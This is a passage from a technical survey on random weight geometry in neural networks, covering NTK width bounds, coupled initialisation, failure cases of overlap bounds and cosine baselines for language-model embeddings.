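Du and colleagues also trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs in 1,000 dimensions, with random labels. As the width grew, the share of input–neuron pairs that changed state fell, and so did the largest distance any weight vector moved. Because the labels were random, the experiment, like the theorem, concerns only fitting the training examples.

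*On the Generalization Power of Overfitted Two-Layer Neural Tangent Kernel Models* (Ju, Lin and Shroff, 2021) studies how well such a network predicts on new inputs, using the linear model that remains if we ignore the switches completely. In two dimensions with 50 examples, the model learned a mixture of waves with frequencies 0, 1, 2 and 4 around the circle. On a mixture with frequencies 3, 5, 7 and 9, it always did worse on new inputs than predicting zero.

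The kernel regime, or lazy regime, is the setting in which few neurons switch and the weights barely move. Yehudai and Shamir's bounds on networks that stay close to their starting weights apply here. But "lazy" describes single neurons better than whole layers. If each of m neurons moves by about 1/√m, the squared movements add up to about 1 at any width. In the experiments in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025) found that the change in each hidden neuron's output vanished as the networks got wider, but the combined change of the layer did not.

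### Coupled initialisation and narrower networks

Practical networks are far narrower than n⁶, and later proofs need much less width. Song and Yang (2019), in *Over-parametrization for Learning and Generalization in Two-Layer Neural Networks*, improved step 2 by measuring the change in H with the square root of the sum of its squared entries instead of the plain sum. For n² entries of size R, this gives nR instead of n²R. The weights may then move by λ₀/n, and a width of order n⁴/λ₀⁴ is enough. Song and Yang reach n² only for inputs that meet extra conditions, such as being nearly perpendicular to one another.

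*Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* (Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues, 2022) improved step 3 by changing the starting weights. The factor 1/√m in the network keeps the starting output small, since a sum of m terms with random signs is about √(m/2). But it also means each neuron has to move by about 1/√m to change the output by 1. Without the factor, each neuron needs to move only about 1/m, but the starting output is about 71 for m = 10,000, and training has to remove it first.

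Coupled initialisation avoids this problem by creating neurons in pairs that share the same random weight vector but have output weights of +1 and −1. Their contributions cancel, so the network initially outputs exactly zero on every input. The two neurons have opposite gradients, so they separate as soon as training begins. Each weight vector now moves by at most order n/(λ₀m). Setting this below the limit of λ₀/n gives a width of order n²/λ₀².

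This method can't easily reduce the width below n², because step 1 already needs about that many neurons to bring H close to its limit. Munteanu and colleagues also prove that some inputs require a width of order n, using n points spaced evenly around a circle with alternating labels. The output must change direction at least once for every three neighbouring points, and each ReLU neuron adds only a fixed number of bends. They left the gap between n and n² open.

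The gap is smaller for random inputs. Razborov (2022), in *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, needs a width of only about the larger of n and (n/d)⁴ when inputs are drawn uniformly from the sphere. He obtains this by tracking the switches more closely. Training could leave the kernel regime if there were many switches in total, or if a smaller number were concentrated on a few inputs, and he rules out each case separately.

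| Proof | Inputs | Width | For n = 1,000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | no two parallel | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Song and Yang | no two parallel | n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 10¹² |
| Munteanu and colleagues | no two parallel | n²/λ₀² | 10⁶ |
| Razborov | random on the sphere | max(n, (n/d)⁴) | 10⁴ |

The last column leaves out constants, logarithms and the factors of λ₀. A layer of 10 neurons in 100 dimensions has as many weights as there are examples. Razborov's experiments on synthetic data suggest that training succeeds far outside the kernel regime, possibly with almost as few weights as examples.

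Classification needs less width, because only the sign of the output matters. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, prove that a width growing like a power of log n is enough if the kernel separates the two classes by a fixed margin γ. Munteanu and colleagues reduced this width from order γ⁻⁸ log n to γ⁻² log n, again with coupled initialisation. The margin can shrink as examples are added. For random labels it is at most of order 1/√n, so γ⁻² log n is at least of order n log n.

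Recent papers still rely on this method. For example, *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) uses a "mirrored" initialisation to keep a wide ReLU network close to its kernel throughout training. However, *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) shows that the standard bound still predicts slower training than measured training curves show.

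### Enough neurons for every input

A much smaller width is enough if we ask only that training can start on every input. If no neuron is on for an input xᵢ, the network's output and the gradient from that example are both zero. At least one neuron that is on must also have an output weight with the same sign as the label yᵢ, since a neuron with the opposite sign can only contribute to the output with the wrong sign.

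As in Safran and Shamir's result on good starting basins, a random neuron is suitable for a given input with probability ½ × ½ = ¼, so the chance that any of the n inputs is left without a suitable neuron is at most n(3/4)^m. This is at most ε if

m ≥ ln(n/ε)/ln(4/3) ≈ 3.48 ln(n/ε).

Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach (2025), in *Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data*, round the constant up to 4, which gives 47 neurons for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.01. They also state that at least 3 ln(n/ε) − 2 neurons are necessary, which is 33 for the same n and ε. If the inputs are exactly perpendicular and half of the labels are positive, the exact requirement is 40.

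The upper bound is sound, but the proof of the lower bound has an inequality reversed and supports only about 1.44 ln(n/ε). The stated lower bound also fails for extremely large n at a fixed ε. About half of the neurons have the right output sign for a given label, so in that case 2 log₂ n neurons, or about 2.9 ln n, are nearly enough. The required number still grows like log n.

Dana and colleagues prove that starting this way is enough for training to reach zero loss, under two conditions. The inputs must be almost perpendicular to one another, and each output weight must start at least as large, in absolute value, as the length of its neuron's weight vector. The difference |aᵢ|² − |wᵢ|² stays constant during gradient flow, so under the second condition an output weight never changes sign. They then show that an input that starts with a suitable neuron always has at least one, and that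 the loss keeps falling as long as every input has one.

The neurons can move far during training, so this is not the kernel regime, and the width is about log n instead of n². However, the theorem requires a very high dimension. Random inputs are close enough to perpendicular when d is at least of order n², so for a given d the theorem covers only about √d examples. In experiments with d = 100 and widths proportional to log n, training almost always reached zero loss with up to 2,900 examples and almost never with more than 3,100. In other dimensions, the number of examples at which training began to fail grew in proportion to d.

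## Cases in which the bound does not apply

Every bound on the overlap T so far assumes that the weight vector points in a uniformly random direction and that we chose v without using the weights. Either assumption can fail in practice. The formula then still gives a tiny probability for a large overlap, even though large overlaps may be common.

### Choosing the direction after seeing the weights

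The bound does not apply to a direction computed from the random vectors themselves, such as the sum of the directions u₁ to u₁₀ of ten random neurons in 1,000 dimensions, scaled to length 1. The ten vectors are nearly perpendicular, so before scaling, their sum has length about √10. Its inner product with each vector is about 1, almost all of which comes from that vector's own term in the sum. After scaling, the overlap with each of the ten is therefore about 1/√10, or 0.32. For a direction fixed in advance, the plain exponential bound gives an overlap this large with a single random vector a probability of at most 2 × 10^−22, and the exact probability is about 5.5 × 10^−25.

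One can test whether v depends on the weights by keeping v, redrawing the weights from a new random seed and measuring the overlaps again. If the overlaps drop to about 1/√d, v depended on the old weights.

The bound does not apply when an attacker uses the weights to choose the direction. In *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) study networks with d input dimensions, trained on data in a subspace with ℓ dimensions outside it. They add up the parts of the weight vectors that lie outside the subspace, with signs that depend on the output weights. The resulting direction overlaps each of the m neurons by about 1/√m. If half of the neurons are on and nearly all dimensions lie outside the subspace, moving the input by ρ in this direction changes the output by about ρ/2. Moving it by ρ in a random direction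 changes the output by about ρ/√(2d), which is 22 times less when d = 1,000. Their proof requires ℓ to be at least 32(m−1)ln(m²d), about 4,000 for ten neurons in 10,000 dimensions, to keep the overlaps between neurons small.

The remedy is to use a bound that holds for every direction someone might choose. If the candidates are fixed before the weights are drawn, the earlier union bound for several directions covers whichever one is chosen. With a million candidates, 10,000 neurons, d = 1,000 and a failure chance of 0.01, the threshold is 0.235, compared with 0.166 for a single direction. If v can be any direction in a fixed subspace, a neuron's largest possible overlap is the length of its projection onto that subspace. For a ten-dimensional subspace and the same layer, we bounded this length by 0.266.

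If v can be any direction at all, there is no useful bound for a single neuron, because v = u is allowed. We can still bound the layer as a whole. By a standard result on the largest singular value of a Gaussian matrix, with high probability no direction has a root-mean-square overlap with the m neurons much above

1/√m + 1/√d.

A direction chosen after seeing n random weight vectors in d dimensions can have a root-mean-square overlap with them of at most about 1/√n + 1/√d. For ten neurons in 1,000 dimensions this limit is 0.35, and the normalised sum of the weight vectors comes close to it. For 10,000 neurons the limit is 0.042, so no direction overlaps more than about 70 of the weight vectors by 0.5 or more.

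Processing can also make vectors depend on each other. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) compares angles in a 384-dimensional embedding space, where independent directions have a typical cosine of 0.051. Subtracting the average from a group of three vectors makes them add up to zero, and if the resulting vectors have similar lengths, their pairwise angles are near 120°, a cosine of −0.5. For k independent vectors of similar length, the cosine after subtraction is about −1/(k−1), so the effect is negligible for a group of 1,000.

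### Weights that are not rotationally symmetric

Suppose each weight is +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability. The weight vector then always has length 1 and always points to a corner of a cube. The overlap with v is a sum of independent terms ±vᵢ/√d, and Hoeffding's inequality gives

P(T ≥ t) ≤ exp(−dt²/2),

which is the plain exponential bound again, for every v.

For random sign vectors, the halved bound ½exp(−dt²/2) on the probability that the overlap is at least t can fail. If v = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, the overlap is √(2/d) whenever the first two signs are both positive, which has probability ¼, but the halved bound at t = √(2/d) is only 0.18. A two-sided bound therefore has to keep its factor of 2. For a layer, this only raises the threshold from 0.166 to 0.170.

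The small-ball bound, which limits the chance of an overlap very close to zero, fails for the same v because the first two signs cancel half of the time, and T is then exactly 0. An input in this direction would leave half of the neurons exactly on their switching boundary, so using the bound to count how many neurons can switch during training would give a wrong answer.

The failure depends on v. If all coordinates of v have the same size, T is close to Gaussian, and for d = 1,000 the chance that it is exactly 0 is 0.025. The Berry–Esseen theorem, which limits how far a sum of independent terms can be from a normal distribution, gives the general rule for random signs:

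P(|T| ≤ s) ≤ 0.8s√d + 1.12 Σ|vᵢ|³.

The last term is 0.035 when v is spread evenly over 1,000 coordinates and 0.79 when v = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2. A proof with sign weights can therefore use a small-ball bound only for inputs spread over many coordinates.

Weights drawn uniformly from an interval are much better behaved, but their directions are not uniformly distributed. *A Sober Look at Neural Network Initializations* (Steinwart, 2019) derives the exact density of the direction, which is proportional to 1/M^d, where M is the largest absolute value among the direction's coordinates. A corner of the cube has M = 1/√d and an axis has M = 1, so for d = 1,000 the density is 10^1500 times higher at a corner than on an axis. The density is higher than for Gaussian weights where M is below about 2.07/√d, and lower elsewhere. At d = 1,000, M is typically close to 1.73/√d for interval weights and about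 3.4/√d for Gaussian weights, so a single neuron's weights are usually enough to tell which distribution they came from.

This large difference hardly affects overlaps with a fixed direction. Scale the interval so that each weight has variance 1. Each weight is then sub-Gaussian with proxy variance 1, so ⟨w, v⟩ satisfies the same exponential bound as for Gaussian weights. To get a bound on T we divide by |w|, and Steinwart shows that the chance of a length far from its typical value falls exponentially in d. The small-ball bound survives too. Keith Ball proved in 1986 that no flat slice through a cube of side 1 has an area above √2, which implies

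P(|⟨w, x⟩| ≤ R) ≤ 0.816R

for every input x of length 1. The Gaussian constant is 0.798. The worst case is again (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2, where random signs failed.

Sparse initialisation is a more serious problem. Suppose each neuron has ten non-zero Gaussian weights in random positions out of d = 1,000, and v is a coordinate axis. In 99% of neurons the overlap T is exactly 0. The other 1% behave as if d were 10, with a typical overlap of 0.32. The average of T² is still exactly 1/d, as it is for interval weights, but the chance that |T| is at least 0.32 is about 0.0034, or about 34 neurons in a layer of 10,000. If v is spread evenly over all coordinates, |T| can never exceed 0.1. A spike of exact zeros among the overlaps is a sign of the problem, and replacing d by the number of non-zero weights corrects the bound when v may be concentrated on a few coordinates.

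### Weights spread unevenly over the space

Gaussian weights can have a larger variance in some directions than in others. This happens, for example, when we treat the weights of a trained layer as a random sample and use them to start a new one. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the weights, λ_max its largest eigenvalue and tr Σ its trace, which is the sum of all the variances. The inner product ⟨w, v⟩ has variance vᵀΣv, and |w|² averages tr Σ, so the typical overlap is about

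√(vᵀΣv / tr Σ),

which is largest for the top eigenvector, at √(λ_max/tr Σ). The ratio tr Σ/λ_max is the effective dimension for that direction, and it takes the place of d.

If a random vector in 1,000 dimensions has variance 100 along one direction and variance 1 along each of the other 999, its effective dimension (the total variance divided by the largest) is 1,099/100, or about 11. Its typical overlap with the high-variance direction is about 0.3. The chance of an overlap of at least 0.5 is about 0.034, compared with 10^−64 if all the variances were equal.

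A randomly chosen test direction v will not reveal this, because T² averages exactly 1/d over uniformly random v whatever the distribution of the weights. We have to look at the top eigenvector of the weights, or at the angles between neurons. Two vectors drawn independently from this distribution have a typical cosine of about √(tr Σ²)/tr Σ, which is 0.095 in the example. That corresponds to an effective dimension of 110 for pairs of neurons, ten times that for the worst fixed direction.

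### Uneven data with evenly spread weights

If the weights are rotationally symmetric and the data are not, the overlap between a weight vector and a fixed v still has the exact distribution we calculated, because that distribution doesn't depend on the data. But the correlation between the neuron's input ⟨w, x⟩ and ⟨v, x⟩, which affects training, does depend on the data.

Braun, Minh and Imaizumi (2025), in *Learning a Single Index Model from Anisotropic Data*, analyse a ReLU neuron trained on a single-index target with Gaussian inputs whose covariance is Q. The correlation is

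⟨w, Qv⟩ / √(⟨w, Qw⟩⟨v, Qv⟩),

and at a random start it is typically about |Qv|/√(⟨v, Qv⟩ tr Q). If Q is the identity matrix, this is 1/√d.

In one of their experiments, d = 1,000 and the inputs have seven times as much variance along v as in any other direction. The typical starting correlation is then 0.083 instead of 0.032, although the angle between w and v is as close to 90° as ever. The target was z² − 1, which has information exponent 2, and within 40,000 samples the neuron learned much faster than with even data. Their theorem for exponents k ≥ 3 gives a sample count of order

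(tr Q/⟨v, Qv⟩) · s₀^(−2(k−2)),

where s₀ is the starting correlation. For k = 3 this comes to about 21,000 in place of a million, ignoring constants.

Uneven data help only if the high-variance directions line up with the target. If the same sevenfold variance is in a direction perpendicular to v, the starting correlation is 1/√1006, no better than for even data. An argument about how fast a neuron learns should use this correlation rather than the angle between the neuron's weights and v.

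### After training starts

On each example, the gradient for a first-layer weight vector w is a multiple of the input x, so plain gradient descent changes w only within the span of the training inputs. With 100 examples in 1,000 dimensions, at least 900 dimensions are orthogonal to that span, and the part of w in those dimensions keeps its random starting value throughout training.

Melamed and colleagues rely on this to analyse trained networks. With step size η and decay λ, weight decay shrinks the untouched part of the weights to (1−ηλ)^n of its starting length after n steps, but neither this nor rescaling the whole weight vector changes that part's direction. The argument doesn't cover optimisers such as Adam, which scale each coordinate separately and so can move the weights out of the span.

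If v is perpendicular to every training input, plain gradient descent does not change ⟨w, v⟩, and we only need to divide it by the new length of w. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly. Melamed and colleagues found that 86 components hold 90% of the variance of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. The remaining 10% is spread over the other 698 dimensions, and gradients change w in those dimensions too.

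Within the span, overlaps quickly stop being random during training, even with directions unrelated to the labels. *Feature Contamination* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) proves this for a classification task in which some input features determine the label and the rest, the background features, are independent of it. A neuron that is on mostly for one class receives most of its updates from that class, and each update contains the background features of its example. Because these features have a positive average in the training data, they add up over many steps, and the neuron is on too rarely for the other class to cancel them. The neuron therefore develops a clear overlap with the background directions. In linear networks, the contributions of the two classes cancel, so this overlap doesn't develop.

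Training can also correlate the adversarial directions of networks that start out independent. Before training, an adversarial direction for one network depends on that network's weights but not on another's. *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) finds that these directions are almost perpendicular for two untrained networks but become correlated after training begins, sometimes after a single step.

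We can still apply the bound to the starting weights if we also limit how far training moves them. If w moves by at most R, its overlap with any v changes by at most 2R/|w|. For standard Gaussian weights in 1,000 dimensions and R = 0.01, the change is at most about 0.0006. This works well in the kernel regime but is useless once neurons turn towards their targets. We then have to follow the overlap step by step, as in the escape-time calculations.

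### Deeper layers

At initialisation, the input to the second layer depends on the first layer's weights but not on the second's, so it counts as a direction fixed in advance. The same reasoning applies at every depth. With 1,000 inputs, ten layers of 1,000 neurons and d = 1,000 throughout, there are ten million overlaps between neurons and their inputs, and with probability 99% all of them are at most 0.204.

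After one training step, the weights of the two layers are no longer independent, because the update to the second layer depends on the first layer's output and the update to the first layer depends on the second layer's weights.

Even before training, the inputs to a deeper layer are not random directions relative to one another. A ReLU layer outputs only positive numbers and zeros, so any two of its outputs have a non-negative inner product. Two perpendicular inputs have a cosine of about 1/π (0.32) after one very wide ReLU layer, and about 0.49 after two. The bound still applies to the overlap between an independently drawn weight vector and either output, but 1/√d is the wrong baseline for the cosine between the outputs.

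### Cosines measured in trained language models

A language model stores a vector, called an embedding, for each token (a word or part of a word). These vectors start out random, and the cosines between them after training show how much of that randomness is left. Luisto measured these cosines for all pairs of tokens in 13 language models. Here are the results for four of the models.

| Model | d | 1/√d | Mean cosine | Standard deviation | d × mean square |
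|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa base | 768 | 0.036 | 0.023 | 0.054 | 2.7 |
| T5 small | 512 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.059 | 3.5 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 0.036 | 0.270 | 0.054 | 58 |
| BERT base, uncased | 768 | 0.036 | 0.442 | 0.098 | 158 |

The last column would be 1 for independent random directions. For GPT-2 and BERT, most of the excess comes from the mean, which suggests that the embeddings share a common component. If 27% of the squared length of every GPT-2 embedding lay along one shared direction and the rest were random, the random part would need about 185 dimensions to produce the observed spread of 0.054. This rough model suggests that subtracting the mean vector would not bring these embeddings back to the 1/√d baseline.

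Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured the mean plus two standard deviations of the embedding cosines in dozens of open models. For random directions this would be 2/√d, and newer models are often closer to that value than older ones.

| Model | d | 2/√d | Measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 2 | 2,560 | 0.040 | 0.055 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.031 | 0.055 | 1.8 |
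| DeepSeek R1 | 7,168 | 0.024 | 0.059 | 2.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 7,168 | 0.024 | 0.068 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.016 | 0.048 | 3.1 |
| GPT OSS 120B | 2,880 | 0.037 | 0.230 | 6.2 |

Guha finds two classes of models, with values either below 0.1 or above 0.2. Nearly all models in the second class use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them, though this doesn't fully explain the split. Guha concludes that models in the first class largely preserve the near-perpendicularity of their random start. This is true in absolute terms, but the random baseline shrinks faster with d than the measured values do. Between the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1, the baseline halves but the measured value falls by only 13%, so the larger model is further from random even though its embeddings are closer to perpendicular.

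Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured the mean squared cosine between the vectors that score each output token in four model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia). It falls roughly like 1/d, though the data are noisy. Random directions would give this result, but so would a very regular arrangement. For any N unit vectors, the mean squared cosine is at least (N−d)/(d(N−1)), which is close to 1/d when N is much larger than d. A value near 1/d therefore means that the vectors are spread about as evenly as possible, whether or not they are random. In the paper's small trained models, the cosines between the most strongly represented features mostly varied less than those between random vectors would.

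### When random directions are a fair baseline

Researchers often compare a measured cosine with the distribution for random vectors to decide whether it is large enough to be significant. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) uses the exact distribution at d = 768 and treats cosines beyond three standard deviations, or 0.108, as significant. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) calculates the mean and variance of the cosine between independent Gaussian vectors to judge how likely negative cosines are. For such vectors, the cosine is negative with probability one half.

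These baselines are fair if two unrelated vectors would be independent and at least one would have a uniformly random direction. This is true of untrained weights and of weight components that training hasn't changed, but it is often false for other vectors in a trained model. By the threshold of 0.108, nearly every pair of GPT-2 token embeddings would count as related, and almost none have a negative cosine.

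*Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) uses the law to compare linear probes, which are directions fitted to read a property off a model's activations, in this case those of Llama 3.1 70B (d = 8,192). The paper compares the probes' cosines with the range expected for random pairs, ±0.036, and concludes that the probes are effectively uncorrelated. The range is correct, since it is 3.29 times 1/√d, but the printed formula also divides by the square root of the number of sampled pairs, which would give the much narrower uncertainty of the mean cosine. A small cosine is also not enough to support the conclusion, because two probes with perpendicular weights can give strongly correlated readings if the activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

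A better baseline keeps everything about the measurement except the relationship being tested. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) compares weight matrices W by the cosine between their products WᵀW, treated as long lists of numbers. For 1,000 pairs of unrelated random matrices, the average cosine was 0.1427, far above zero, because WᵀW always has a positive diagonal. For matrices with h rows and d columns, the expected value is about h/(h+d+1), which gives 0.1427 for h = 128 and d = 768. When the comparison takes the data into account, the paper also multiplies the random matrices by the main directions of the activations, scaled by their spread. Otherwise, unrelated matrices could appear related just because the data occupy few dimensions.

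For embeddings, the simplest substitutes for the bound are the cosines between pairs known to be unrelated, or between random vectors drawn with the same mean and covariance as the real ones.

### A diagnostic procedure

To check whether the bounds apply to a given layer, we can sample overlaps and compare them with the exact law.

1. Choose v without using the weights. It is best to test several directions, including the one that matters for the argument, a coordinate axis and a vector with all coordinates of similar size.
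2. Compute T = ⟨w, v⟩/|w| for N weight vectors, from one wide layer or from many random seeds.
3. Average T² and multiply by d. For uniformly random directions the result is 1, with a standard error of about √(2/N).
4. Count the overlaps far from zero and those very close to zero, and compare both counts with the exact law. For a full comparison, convert each T to T√(d−1)/√(1−T²) and plot the values against Student's distribution with d−1 degrees of freedom.

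The table shows what to expect for d = 1,000 and N = 10,000.

| Weights and direction | d × mean of T² | Overlaps beyond ±0.1 | Overlaps within ±0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly random directions, any fixed v | 1.00 | 15 | 252 |
| The same, with v the normalised sum of ten of the neurons | 1.10 | 25 | 252 |
| Interval weights, v an axis | 1.00 | 0 | 183 |
| Random signs, v = (1, 1, 0, …, 0)/√2 | 1.00 | 0 | 5,000 |
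| Ten non-zero weights per neuron, v an axis | 1.00 | 77 | 9,900 |
| Variance 100 along v and 1 elsewhere | 79 | 7,500 | 25 |

The variance check in step 3 does not detect three of the five departures from the uniform distribution, so step 4 is needed. Even in the uniform case, the count beyond ±0.1 varies by about 4 between samples, so a count of 20 would not be a cause for concern.

The checks detect uneven spread only if v lies along a high-variance direction, so we also have to search for one. We find the top eigenvector of the average of wwᵀ over half of the neurons, then run the checks on the other half with this eigenvector as v. We use separate neurons for the checks because the eigenvector depends on the ones used to find it. With 5,000 uniformly random neurons in 1,000 dimensions, d times the mean of T² is about 2.1 on the neurons used for the search and about 1 on the others. If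 it is well above 1 on the others, the weights are unevenly spread, and d divided by that value is the effective dimension to use in the bounds for that direction.
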